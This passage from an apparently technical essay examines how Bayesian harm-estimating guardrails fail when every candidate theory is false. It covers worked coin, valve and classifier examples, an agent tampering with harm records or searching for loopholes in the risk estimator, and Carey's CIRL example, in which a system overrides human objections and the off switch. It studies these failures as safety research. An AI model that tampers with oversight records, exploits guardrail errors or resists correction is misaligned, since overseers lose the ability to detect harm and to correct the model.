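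as long as both divergences are finite. If $\tau_1$ has the smaller divergence, the log odds in its favour rise by this difference per observation on average. The odds themselves grow exponentially, and the prior odds soon stop mattering. The same holds for every pair in a finite set, so if one theory has the smallest divergence, its posterior tends to 1.

In the coin example, suppose the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so that theory A (50 per cent heads) and theory B (80 per cent heads) are both false. On average, A's log likelihood falls behind the true theory's by 0.020 nats per toss and B's by 0.105, so the log odds of A against B rise by 0.085 nats per toss. After a hundred tosses at that rate, the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of about 4,700. If the real coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time, the log odds would instead shift towards B, by an average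 of 0.054 nats per toss.

Only the difference between the divergences affects the odds. If A has a posterior of 0.9999, it could be almost right or it could be a poor theory whose only rival is worse.

### A fair coin and two biased theories

If two theories fit equally badly, the drift is zero and chance alone moves the posterior. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair, but the prior gives the fair-coin theory zero. Two other theories have a prior of one half each. Under one of them the chance of heads is $p$, which is greater than one half, and under the other it is $1-p$. If $S_t$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails after $t$ tosses, the log odds are

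$$\log\frac{P(\tau_p \mid D)}{P(\tau_{1-p} \mid D)} = S_t \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log odds follow a random walk that goes up one step for each head and down one step for each tail. With $p = 0.6$, each step is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405 nats. The excess of heads over tails, $S_t$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$, which is 20 after 400 tosses. An excess of one standard deviation means 210 heads and 190 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin. The odds in favour of the 0.6 theory over the 0.4 theory are then $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. The fair-coin theory gives that sequence about 61 times the probability that the 0.6 theory does, but its posterior stays at zero because its prior is zero.

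More tosses make the false confidence worse. After a million tosses a typical excess is 1,000, which corresponds to odds of about $10^{176}$ to 1. The chance that the odds are then closer than 100 to 1 is under 1 per cent. Yet neither theory keeps its lead, because a random walk of this kind crosses zero again and again for ever. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far it goes in between: for any small $\epsilon$, the log odds exceed

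$$(1-\epsilon)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\sqrt{2t \log\log t}$$

at infinitely many times, and they go equally far in the other direction infinitely often. Each theory's posterior therefore comes as close as you like to 1 and as close as you like to 0, over and over, and never converges.

An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie behaves like one for a long time. If the coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the 0.6 theory fits slightly better, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. The drift in its favour takes about 250,000 tosses to become as large as the typical chance fluctuation.

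Suppose that the 0.6 theory puts the chance of harm from some action at 30 per cent and the 0.4 theory puts it at 1 per cent. The rule of Proposition 3.3, which picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, uses the 1 per cent figure whenever tails outnumber heads by nine or more. After 400 tosses, this happens about a third of the time. A credible set with $\alpha = 0.005$ excludes one of the two theories whenever heads and tails differ by 14 or more, which at that point happens about half the time. The guardrail's estimate therefore depends on luck, and more data doesn't help.

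The supermartingale argument from the previous section fails here. Each head multiplies the odds against the 0.6 theory by 2/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/2. The coin is fair, so the expected multiplier is 13/12. Because this exceeds 1, Ville's inequality does not apply. For any positive $\alpha$ the designer chooses, each theory will drop out of the credible set infinitely often.

### Replacing the truth with the best fit

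Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting their result on independent data to the case where the true theory $\tau^*$ is not in the set, by replacing $\tau^*$ with $\mathcal{T}$, the set of theories with the smallest divergence from it. They propose, without proof, that the total posterior of $\mathcal{T}$ would then tend to 1, and that the theory with the largest posterior would eventually always be in $\mathcal{T}$.

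The claim is correct for a finite candidate set if the smallest divergence is finite. Every theory outside $\mathcal{T}$ then loses log odds to the members of $\mathcal{T}$ at a positive average rate, so its posterior tends to 0. The result does not determine how the posterior divides within $\mathcal{T}$. In the example with two biased theories, $\mathcal{T}$ contains both, so its posterior is 1 before the first toss.

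The harm bound does not survive the replacement, though. Let $\sigma$ be the theory in $\mathcal{T}$ that has the largest posterior at the time, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the cautious theory as before. The one-line proof of Proposition 3.3 becomes

$$P(\sigma \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\sigma \mid D)\,h_{\sigma}(x)$$

and so $h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \ge h_\sigma(x)$. The cautious estimate is at least as high as the harm estimate of one well-fitting false theory. The true probability of harm does not appear anywhere in the argument, and a bound on it would need a further assumption that connects $h_\sigma$ to $h_{\tau^*}$.

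Suppose, in the example of the 60 per cent coin, that the priors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and that the action actually causes harm half the time. Before the first toss, the guardrail's estimate is B's 30 per cent, which is too low but high enough to block the action at a threshold of 20 per cent. At the average rate of learning, A becomes the cautious theory after about 15 tosses, and the estimate falls to 1 per cent. With a credible set at $\alpha = 0.005$, this fall happens after about 37 tosses. In the long run the estimate stays at 1 per cent. The data make the guardrail less safe because they count against B, the only theory that predicted much harm, and there is no better theory to replace it.

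### The general theorem and its conditions

In 1966, Robert Berk showed that when the model is incorrect, the posterior eventually concentrates, under certain conditions, on a set of parameter values that he called the asymptotic carrier. The carrier may contain more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to a limit within it.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to sets of theories that no finite list of parameters can describe. They prove that, for any fixed distance, the posterior probability of all theories further than that from the best-fitting theory tends to 0. The result requires that the observations be independent draws from one distribution and that some best-fitting theory have a finite divergence from the truth. For every other theory in the set, the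 ratio of its probability for an observation to the best-fitting theory's probability must also have a finite average under the truth.

They also require the prior to give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best-fitting theory, where a neighbourhood consists of theories that fit almost as well. For a countable set of theories, this holds if the set contains the best-fitting theory and the prior gives that theory positive probability.

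The last condition limits the complexity of the set. A limited number of convex groups must cover the theories in any given range of distances from the best fit. A group is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, meaning every weighted average of their probabilities. Every theory in each group, including the mixtures, must fit clearly worse than the best-fitting theory. A finite set meets this condition because each theory can form its own group, but an infinite set may not. When the theorem applies, a more complex set slows the convergence.

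Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler proof and explain why convexity is useful. Given the condition on the prior, a group's posterior tends to 0 if the group is convex and every member's divergence exceeds the smallest divergence overall by at least some fixed amount, but without convexity this gap does not guarantee that the posterior tends to 0.

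Convergence to a false theory can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a statistician who wants to learn how one quantity depends on another and assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, every theory in the set is false, but under suitable conditions the posterior still converges to the correct relationship between the quantities. For a harm guardrail, the equivalent would be a best-fitting theory that is wrong about many things but right about harm, which the theorem does not guarantee.

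Kleijn and van der Vaart also consider ties, where more than one theory fits best. In their example, the theories are normal distributions with variance 1 and means that are either at most −1 or at least 1. The true mean is 0, so the theories with means −1 and 1 fit equally well. Under similar conditions, the posterior gathers near the set of best-fitting theories but, as with the coin, need not settle on one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart call the example "somewhat artificial". They know of no examples that are more interesting in the large sets that concern them, and ties cannot happen in a convex set.

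Convexity also recovers part of the guarantee from the previous section. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that in a convex set the average ratio of any theory's probability to the best-fitting theory's probability is at most 1 under the truth, which is the inequality a supermartingale needs. For a countable set, it is enough that the best-fitting theory fits at least as well as every mixture of the set's theories. The inverse of the best-fitting theory's posterior is then a supermartingale, even though the theory is false. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

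Theories A and B show when this works. If the real coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, A fits better than B or any mixture of the two, since the mixtures all give heads a probability above one half. The odds on B then fall by 12 per cent per toss in expectation, so the designer can use Ville's inequality to bound the chance that A ever leaves the credible set. If the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a mixture of two parts A and one part B has exactly the right probability. The odds on B then rise by 12 per cent per toss in expectation, so Ville's inequality gives no such bound, even though the logarithm of the odds falls on average and the posterior concentrates on A in the long run. Where the bound does hold, it guards only against losing A's harm estimate of 1 per cent.

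### Sets with no best fit, and infinite divergences

An infinite set may have no best-fitting theory. In an example by Ramamoorthi and colleagues, the observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The $k$th theory spreads a probability of $b_k$ evenly over that interval and puts the rest between 1 and 1.5, where no observation falls. The numbers $b_k$ rise towards one half without reaching it, so each theory fits better than the one before.

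Suppose $b_k = k/(2(k+1))$ and the prior halves with each step down the list. The 12th theory then has the largest posterior after 100 observations, and the 120th has the largest after 10,000. Each theory's posterior tends to 0. If the theories alternated between high and low harm estimates along the list, the leading theory's estimate would also alternate forever.

Ramamoorthi and colleagues also construct a case in which a best-fitting theory exists and the prior gives positive probability to theories near it, but the posterior ends up far away. The best fit is the uniform distribution from 0 to 2. Its close neighbours belong to a continuous family, and each excludes observations in a narrow strip just below 1. Each neighbour has infinite divergence because an observation eventually falls in its strip. The true distribution produces observations extremely close to 1 so quickly that the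 data eliminate these neighbours before the posterior can concentrate on them. The posterior goes instead to theories that put more than half of their probability on a single whole number, 3 or higher, that never occurs.

If every divergence is infinite, the derivation from the law of large numbers fails because the difference between two infinite divergences is undefined. Suppose the two theories are normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 10. The data come from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is also centred on 0 but has such heavy tails that it has no mean. With equal priors, the log odds in favour of the first theory are $10t(5 - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the $t$ observations. The average of any number of Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, and it exceeds 5 with probability 0.063. So however many observations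 there are, there is a 6 per cent chance that the posterior favours the theory centred on 10, and when it does, the odds in that theory's favour will probably be very large.

### When the posterior never finds the best theory

The most troubling failure for countable sets can occur even when all divergences are finite and the set contains a best-fitting theory. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, study a learner that predicts a label, 0 or 1, from an infinite list of features, each also 0 or 1. Each classifier in the set predicts that the label equals one particular feature. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner turns each classifier into a theory by adding a constant error rate $\theta$, the probability that the label differs from the feature.

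A fair coin decides each label. Feature 0 is wrong with probability $\mu$, say 20 per cent, and its classifier is the best in the set. Every other feature is wrong with a higher probability $\mu'$, say 30 per cent, but these errors occur only on hard examples. On easy examples, the other features all match the label. On hard examples, in the simplest version, each is an independent coin flip, so 60 per cent of the examples are hard. All the theories are false because each treats only one feature as relevant, whereas the features other than feature 0 together show whether an example is easy.

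After 1,000 examples, the best classifier with its best error rate has a log-likelihood of about −722 bits (base-2 logarithms). One of the worse classifiers gets every example right only if it is right by chance on about 600 hard ones, which has probability $2^{-600}$. The list of classifiers is infinite, though, so one of the first $2^{600}$ or so has probably done this. If the prior of the $k$th classifier is roughly $1/k$, this classifier has a log prior of about −600 bits and a log-likelihood near 0. Apart from terms that grow more slowly, the posterior odds favor it over the best classifier by about 122 bits, or $2^{122}$ to 1.

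The lucky classifier will be wrong on about 30 per cent of future examples, so its posterior will collapse. By then another classifier further down the list will have a perfect record. At any given time, some bad theory therefore has a higher posterior than the best one, even though each bad theory eventually falls below it.

Grünwald and Langford prove that this happens whenever $\mu' < H(\mu)/2$, where $H(\mu)$ is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias $\mu$. As data accumulate, the probability that the classifier with the highest posterior has error rate $\mu'$ tends to 1. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior does no better in the limit. The gap between the learner's error rate and the best classifier's is largest when the best classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the Bayesian learner can then be wrong almost 36 per cent of the time indefinitely. They also prove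 that the learner's running average error cannot stay above $H(\mu)$. If the best classifier errs on 1 per cent of examples, that bound is about 8 per cent, so the damage is smaller when some theory in the set is very good.

This is a counterexample to the suggestion that $\mathcal{T}$ can replace the truth in any countable set. If the designer restricts $\theta$ to a finite list such as $0.001, 0.002, \ldots, 0.999$, the set of theories is countable. The theory that combines feature 0 with an error rate of 0.2 is the only best-fitting one and has a positive prior, but its posterior still tends to 0.

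The theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart does not apply because the set fails the condition on complexity. Any cover of the bad classifiers by finitely many convex groups must include mixtures of many bad classifiers. Such a mixture gives the correct label high probability on easy examples, where the classifiers agree, and close to even odds on hard ones, where they disagree. It loses only about 600 bits over 1,000 examples, so it fits better than the best single theory.

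The arrangement of features is contrived, and in a finite set the problem eventually goes away. With a million bad classifiers, the last perfect record is lost after about 33 examples. But the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of theories, so if the set contained every theory with a description of up to a million bits, bad theories could stay ahead by luck for more than a million examples. The prior that Bengio suggests, which halves with each extra bit of description, also falls off at about the required rate if it takes about $\log_2 k$ bits to specify the $k$th theory.

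The data contain enough information to find the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford point to a method that does so in the limit. It picks the classifier with the lowest guaranteed error rate, calculated from the classifier's errors so far and its prior probability. Bayes' rule fails because of how it rewards a lucky fit when every theory considered is false. Tempered posteriors, which give the data less weight, are one attempt to correct this.

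### What a posterior means when every theory is false

Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls the puzzle of priors over false theories the interpretive problem. On the usual reading, a theory's probability is the probability that it is true, so a researcher who knows that it is false must give it probability zero.

Scientists rarely do this. Vassend's example is a formula for a tropical storm's maximum wind speed as a function of its minimum pressure. Scientists fit the formula to data even though it rests on idealised assumptions they know to be false, which makes every setting of its parameters false as well. Linguists do something similar when they assign probabilities to family trees in which languages split instantly and never influence each other again.

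One reply is that the probability is for the statement that a theory is the best in the set, not that it is true. The statistician Stephen Walker proposed a version of this in 2013, in which the prior describes beliefs about which theory has the smallest divergence from the truth. Vassend objects to this because of a difficulty Walker was aware of. Bayes' rule then combines a prior about which theory is best with likelihoods that assume a theory is true. The theory that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads gives a probability to every sequence of tosses, but the statement that 60 per cent is the best value on the list doesn't, because it leaves open how the coin really behaves.

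Others have argued that models are neither true nor false, and that researchers should report only the odds between them. Vassend replies that this leaves the meaning of the odds just as unclear.

*New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* defends two other answers. On the verisimilitude reading, the number assigned to a theory is the probability that it is the closest to the truth of the theories in the set. Unlike Walker's proposal, this reading still assigns the probability to the theory itself, but changes what the probability means. On the counterfactual reading, which Vassend credits to Jan Sprenger, the number is the probability the theory would have if one of the theories in the set were true. Vassend argues that each reading can be translated into the other. Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, finds this basically correct but says that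 the technical details need correction.

Both readings compare theories only with one another. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, Vassend (2016) argued that Bayesian inference can accommodate the idea that one theory is closer to the truth than another, but hardly the idea that a theory is approximately true in an absolute sense. Absolute closeness matters more for safety, because the closest theory on a bad list may be far from the truth, and a guardrail that relies on it can approve a lethal action.

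The verisimilitude reading also depends on a measure of closeness. Suppose the measure is KL divergence in the coin example with two biased theories. After 210 heads and 190 tails, the reading gives odds of 3,300 to 1 that the 0.6 theory is closer to the truth than the 0.4 theory, although they are equally close. A guardrail designer would prefer a measure that counts errors about harm, but the ordinary posterior would not track such a measure because it favours theories that predict the observations well.

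The coin example makes more sense on the counterfactual reading. If the chance of heads were either 0.6 or 0.4, those tosses would justify odds of 3,300 to 1. The harm bound for dependent data also makes sense on this reading. If one of the listed theories were true, the bound would fail with probability at most $\delta$. But a designer who knows that none of them is true still can't tell from the bound how often the guardrail will underestimate harm.

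## Why a well-fitting theory can understate harm

When the true theory is missing, the posterior usually concentrates on the best-fitting theory in the set, and the guardrail takes its harm estimates from that theory. KL divergence measures fit as an average over everything the system observes. But a guardrail needs the probability that a particular action causes harm in a particular context, and a theory that predicts well on average can still predict badly for that action.

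### The error in a single context

Suppose that each observation consists of a context $x$, which includes the agent's action, and a record of whether harm followed. Let $p(x)$ be the true frequency of the context, and let $\epsilon$ be the KL divergence of a theory $\tau$ from the true theory. The chain rule for KL divergence splits $\epsilon$ into the theory's error about how often each context occurs and its errors about harm, weighted by frequency:

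$$\epsilon = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_\tau) + \sum_x p(x)\, d\big(h_{\tau^*}(x) \parallel h_\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $p_\tau$ is the theory's distribution over contexts, and $d(a \parallel b)$ is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with harm probabilities $a$ and $b$. None of the terms can be negative, so no single term exceeds the total. Pinsker's inequality adds that $d(a \parallel b)$ is at least $2(a-b)^2$. Together they give

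$$\left|h_{\tau^*}(x) - h_\tau(x)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2\,p(x)}}$$

A theory with $\epsilon = 0.001$ fits so well that the true theory gains only about one nat on it per thousand observations. In a context that makes up 10 per cent of the data, the first theory's harm estimate is off by at most 0.07. In a context that makes up 1 per cent, the limit is 0.22. At 0.01 per cent, the formula gives 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

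Pinsker's inequality is loose when probabilities are small, and the exact divergence gives a tighter limit in common contexts. If the theory puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent in a context that makes up a tenth of the data, the true chance is at most 2.7 per cent. In rare contexts, even the exact divergence can allow a large error. A theory that predicts a 1 per cent chance of harm where harm is certain loses $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, each time the context comes up. If that happens once in 5,000 observations, the mistake adds only 0.0009 nats to the average loss.

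The average error across contexts, weighted by how often they occur in the data, is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, or 0.022 in this example. This average can understate the error an agent will face, because the agent chooses its actions and may spend most of its time in a context that was rare in the data. If a context goes from one observation in 10,000 to every observation, its weight in the average grows 10,000-fold.

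For an action that nobody has tried, $p(x)$ is zero and the harm term vanishes from the sum, so the theory can assign any harm probability without changing its fit. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026), a paper on when agents can trust learned models of the world, proves a theorem about this situation using a family of two-step worlds in which an agent falls short of the best possible reward by the same amount $c$. The shortfall comes from the agent's decision rule in some of these worlds and from its world model in others. The agent sees the same data in all of them, however long it runs, so any estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from the decision rule has a worst-case error of at least $c/2$. The world model may be perfectly accurate about everything the agent visits and wrong only about actions the agent never tries. Trying those actions would show where the shortfall comes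 from, but one of them could be lethal.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a task on the web often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. If an agent understands a rare step poorly, this may go unnoticed until a long plan requires that step. They prove that an agent with a fixed, imperfect policy cannot keep its failure rate below a uniform limit on every goal, and they instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their algorithm checks each estimate against a reference value for the transition's probability, but no such value exists for an untried action.

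### How more data remove the pessimistic theory

The cautious rules use a pessimistic theory to evaluate an action only while that theory remains plausible. Its plausibility depends on how well it fits all the data, most of which may have nothing to do with the action.

Suppose that a pessimistic theory $\tau_p$ fits worse than the best-fitting theory $\tau_b$ by $\Delta$ nats per observation. At the average rate of learning, its posterior odds against $\tau_b$ shrink by a factor of $e^{-\Delta}$ with each observation. It leaves the credible set when those odds fall to about $\alpha$, which happens after roughly

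$$t \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln\big(P(\tau_p)/P(\tau_b)\big)}{\Delta}$$

observations. With equal priors, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the exit comes after 92 observations. If the pessimistic theory starts with a tenth of the other's prior, it comes after 46.

The time to exclusion grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so reducing $\alpha$ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only doubles it, to 184 observations. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of excluding the true theory, but it gives no such bound for a false theory that is right about the danger.

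When the true theory is among the candidates, this exit helps by removing far-fetched fears. The same arithmetic applies when every candidate is false.

### Two wrong theories about a valve

An invented example shows how the rules compare. An agent runs a chemical plant and records each day whether an alarm sounds. It has two theories with equal priors. Under the sensor theory, a faulty sensor sets off the alarm on 25 per cent of days. Under the pressure theory, high pressure sets it off on 35 per cent of days. The agent proposes to run the plant with its relief valve closed, which nobody has done before. The chance of an explosion would then be 1 per cent under the sensor theory and 50 per cent under the pressure theory.

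Both theories are false. The alarm sounds on 20 per cent of days, independently from day to day, and closing the valve would cause an explosion 40 per cent of the time. The sensor theory is 0.007 nats per day from the truth about alarms and the pressure theory is 0.054, so $\Delta$ is 0.047. The table shows the harm estimate for closing the valve if learning proceeds at its average rate. The fourth column uses the rule in Proposition 3.3, and the last column uses the credible set with $\alpha = 0.01$.

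| Days observed | Posterior of pressure theory | Posterior average | Largest product | Credible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.28 | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 0.13 | 7.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 0.014 | 1.7% | 1% | 50% |
| 120 | 0.0035 | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |

With a threshold of 10 per cent, a guardrail that uses the posterior average permits the closed valve after 32 days. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 permits it after 83 days, and the one that uses the credible set permits it after 98, though chance typically moves this last date by about 40 days either way. The two more cautious guardrails therefore delay permission by about two months. After that, all three permit an action that causes an explosion two times in five, and they continue to permit it as long as the only new data are alarm records.

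By day 120 the credible set gives a slightly lower estimate than the posterior average, even though it was designed to be more cautious. It has dropped the pressure theory, which still has a little weight in the average.

To keep the pressure theory in the set through ten years of daily records, the designer would need an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-75}$. The guardrail would then also have to account for an enormous number of absurd theories. Weakening the effect of each observation can also keep the pressure theory in the set longer, but it slows learning.

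The first explosions don't correct the mistake quickly either. After 1,000 days of alarm records, the log odds favour the sensor theory by about 47 nats. Suppose the agent then closes the valve every day, and the plant is rebuilt after each explosion. Each explosion reduces the sensor theory's lead by 3.9 nats, and each day without one increases it by 0.7. At the average rate, the pressure theory returns to the credible set after about 38 attempts and 15 explosions. It takes this long because the posterior combines the evidence from alarms and explosions, so the explosions have to count against a lead that came from predicting alarms.

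### When the records leave out the harm

That calculation assumed that explosions show up in the data, but Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which harm may not. They compare two theories of a variable that is supposed to indicate harm. Under the occurrence theory, the variable is 1 when harm has occurred. Under the recording theory, it is 1 when the system records that harm has occurred. The theories agree about all other observations.

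As long as the recording process works, the two theories make identical predictions, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. In the exit-time formula, $\Delta$ is zero, so the exit never happens. Accurate labels do not help, however many the designer collects, because both theories predict them equally well.

A similar limit appears when a system infers a person's goal from their behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a person whose action is optimal for both their real goal and another one. The system's belief in the real goal then stays below 1, even if the person is perfectly rational. If the action is the only best choice for each goal, seeing it doesn't change the belief.

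If the recording process fails, the data start to favour the wrong theory. Suppose the two theories have equal priors and an accident happens, but the record shows no harm. If the recording theory gave that record a probability of 99 per cent and the occurrence theory gave it 1 per cent, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of the recording theory. A second false record raises them to 9,801 to 1, and the occurrence theory drops out of a credible set with $\alpha = 0.005$.

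An agent may have a reason to cause such a failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the state of the world into a part that indicates harm and everything else. The indicator is reliable except in a few states that are hard to reach. The agent can try to reach those states so that the system records no harm when harm has occurred. Under the recording theory, this tampering counts as an improvement because it lowers the probability of recorded harm.

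The credible set offers some protection. Bengio and colleagues point out that it contains both theories until the recording process fails, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. If tampering itself counts as harm under the occurrence theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, whenever it comes. This is the strongest argument for using the cautious maximum instead of the posterior average, because the maximum gives the dangerous interpretation full weight no matter how many records accumulate.

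The protection requires the occurrence theory to be in the candidate set with enough prior mass. If the designer leaves it out, the guardrail has only the recording theory, which fits the records perfectly, with zero divergence. The context error formula still holds, but it limits only the error about recorded harm. A better candidate would treat the harm and the record as separate variables, so it could predict harm even when it predicts a record that shows none. No amount of data would distinguish it from the recording theory either, so with $\alpha = 0.005$, it would stay in the set only if the designer gave it at least about a two-hundredth of the recording theory's prior.

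### An agent that searches for mistakes

So far, the guardrail has erred only because the agent happened to propose the action that the surviving theory misjudged. But a capable agent examines many actions and keeps those with high expected reward that pass the check. This search is harmless as long as the true theory is in the credible set. If it isn't, the search can find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly allows.

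Suppose a guardrail catches 99.9 per cent of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent. A dangerous action chosen at random gets through one time in a thousand. If an agent can try 1,000 different ones, the probability that at least one gets through is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. If dangerous actions also tend to be the rewarding ones, as they were in the exploding bandit, seeking reward leads the agent towards them even without ill intent.

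Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A margin of safety is a partial answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets the guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error, and sets a separate limit on the risk that remains over a whole deployment. A margin works when the designer knows roughly how large the errors can be. At the chemical plant, a threshold below 1 per cent would have blocked the closed valve, but a designer who trusted the sensor theory had no reason to choose one that low.

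The size of the margin also has to depend on the decision. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. In other cases, a world model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next and still give the correct value for every policy. Zhu and colleagues therefore let an agent follow its world model only when the predicted advantage over a reference behaviour exceeds a bound on the error relevant to that comparison.

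In one of their tests, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 69 per cent of the tasks in a tool-use benchmark on its own, 23 per cent when it always relied on the world model, and 78 per cent with their rule. On two other benchmarks, always relying on the world model helped slightly, so the danger varies with the task.

One version of the error bound requires calibration cases that resemble future decisions, which is doubtful when an agent is searching for exceptions. Another version remains valid when the agent chooses its proposals based on earlier results, but it requires samples of every action in every state. Such sampling is acceptable when the possible mistake is a bad web search, but not for the relief valve.

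### The off-switch guarantee and Carey's counterexample

Researchers had a similar argument some years earlier about a guarantee that rested on uncertainty over human preferences. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but does not know how much utility an action would bring. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. They prove that if the person always makes the right choice, proposing is never worse for the robot than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

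*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, who co-authored the theorem. An assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because Alice will refuse if the value is negative. If Rob instead believes that the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so asking gains only 0.5. If the range starts at zero, asking gains nothing, because Rob has already ruled out the possibility that Alice would dislike the hotel.

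Neth objects that Rob may also misunderstand Alice's answer. With the range from −10 to 90, a 2 per cent chance of mishearing it is enough for Rob to do better by booking without asking, even when his beliefs about the hotel are sound.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a system whose assumptions about its reward function may be wrong. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of games that includes the off-switch game, and a system is incorrigible if it resists correction. In Carey's game, a safe action is always worth 1 to the person, while a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. The system has the correct prior over those preferences, but its model leaves out the 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error in its reward function. With the error, it values the risky action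 at 2 or 54.

The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because that action appears best under either preference. It also assigns a probability of under 1 per cent to the person choosing at random, so it can treat any objection as a mistake. In 5 per cent of games the person loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2, so she expects to lose overall whatever her strategy. An off switch does not help, because shutting down is worth 0 to the system and continuing appears to be worth 2 or 54.

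The off-switch theorem requires the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences to be correct, and here they are not. The system is uncertain about the person's preferences but certain of a false reward function, so the correct one effectively has a prior of zero. Carey notes that a faulty prior would produce the same failure after a trivial change to the game. A hard-coded shutdown command works better, giving the person an average of 0.9 per game. But if the system can avoid the state in which the command works, the loss returns.

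Another of Carey's examples closely resembles the harm-recording problem. An earlier proposal had the system obey the person for a trial period, then defer to them permanently if its model had not predicted their choices accurately. Carey imagines a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents both as a single action. The person always takes the good one. The system predicts this single action perfectly, passes the trial, and then takes the bad one every time.

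Defenders of the theorem replied that nobody had claimed it covered such cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a robot too confident in its estimates would be hard to correct, and had left misspecification to future work. In the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post about the theorem's assumptions, one contributor writes that, as far as they know, the designers "never believed it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced". The contributor adds that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help designers much, because they want an off switch mainly for cases in which something else has gone wrong.

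Russell replied more substantially to a related criticism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an exchange reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that the system could become certain of a terrible goal only if the prior gave every other goal zero probability. He added that a prior that excluded the true utility function might still do little damage. If it included a substitute that differed by 0.1 per cent, a system maximising the substitute would still deliver at least 99.9 per cent of the achievable utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute answered that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on something far from human values. The post concluded that the dispute depended on whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

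Russell's substitute is close to the truth in the sense that matters for safety, because he measures its distance from the truth by what people receive from the actions the system chooses. KL divergence measures that distance on data the system has already seen. The sensor theory was within 0.007 nats per day of the truth about the alarms, yet it understated the danger of the closed valve by a factor of 40.

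## Continuous sets, where every single theory has prior mass zero

Russell's reply to the critics relied on an almost correct substitute theory in the candidate set. A continuous set contains many such theories. As in the example of the uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, the region around the truth can gain probability even though each theory in it has prior probability zero. This is because Bayes' rule multiplies the region's prior probability by the average likelihood inside it.

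The posterior reliably concentrates around the true theory in simple problems like the coin, but in more complex problems it can concentrate around a false theory, even if every region around the true one has positive prior probability.

### Doob's exceptions

Doob's theorem covers continuous sets of theories as well as countable ones. It guarantees that the posterior converges to the truth, except for a set of theories whose total prior probability is zero. In a continuous set, convergence means that the posterior concentrates in every neighbourhood of the true theory. But each individual theory in such a set has a prior of zero, so any of them could be an exception.

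*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a simple example of how little Doob's theorem can guarantee. An agent who is certain that an unknown number is zero will never learn that it has any other value. The theorem still holds because her prior gives all the other values a total probability of zero. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) says the theorem's major drawback is that it doesn't show which theories are exceptions or how many there are. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) still recommends it as an easy way to guarantee convergence almost everywhere for many practical models, but warns that the exceptions can form a very large set when a theory has infinitely many parameters.

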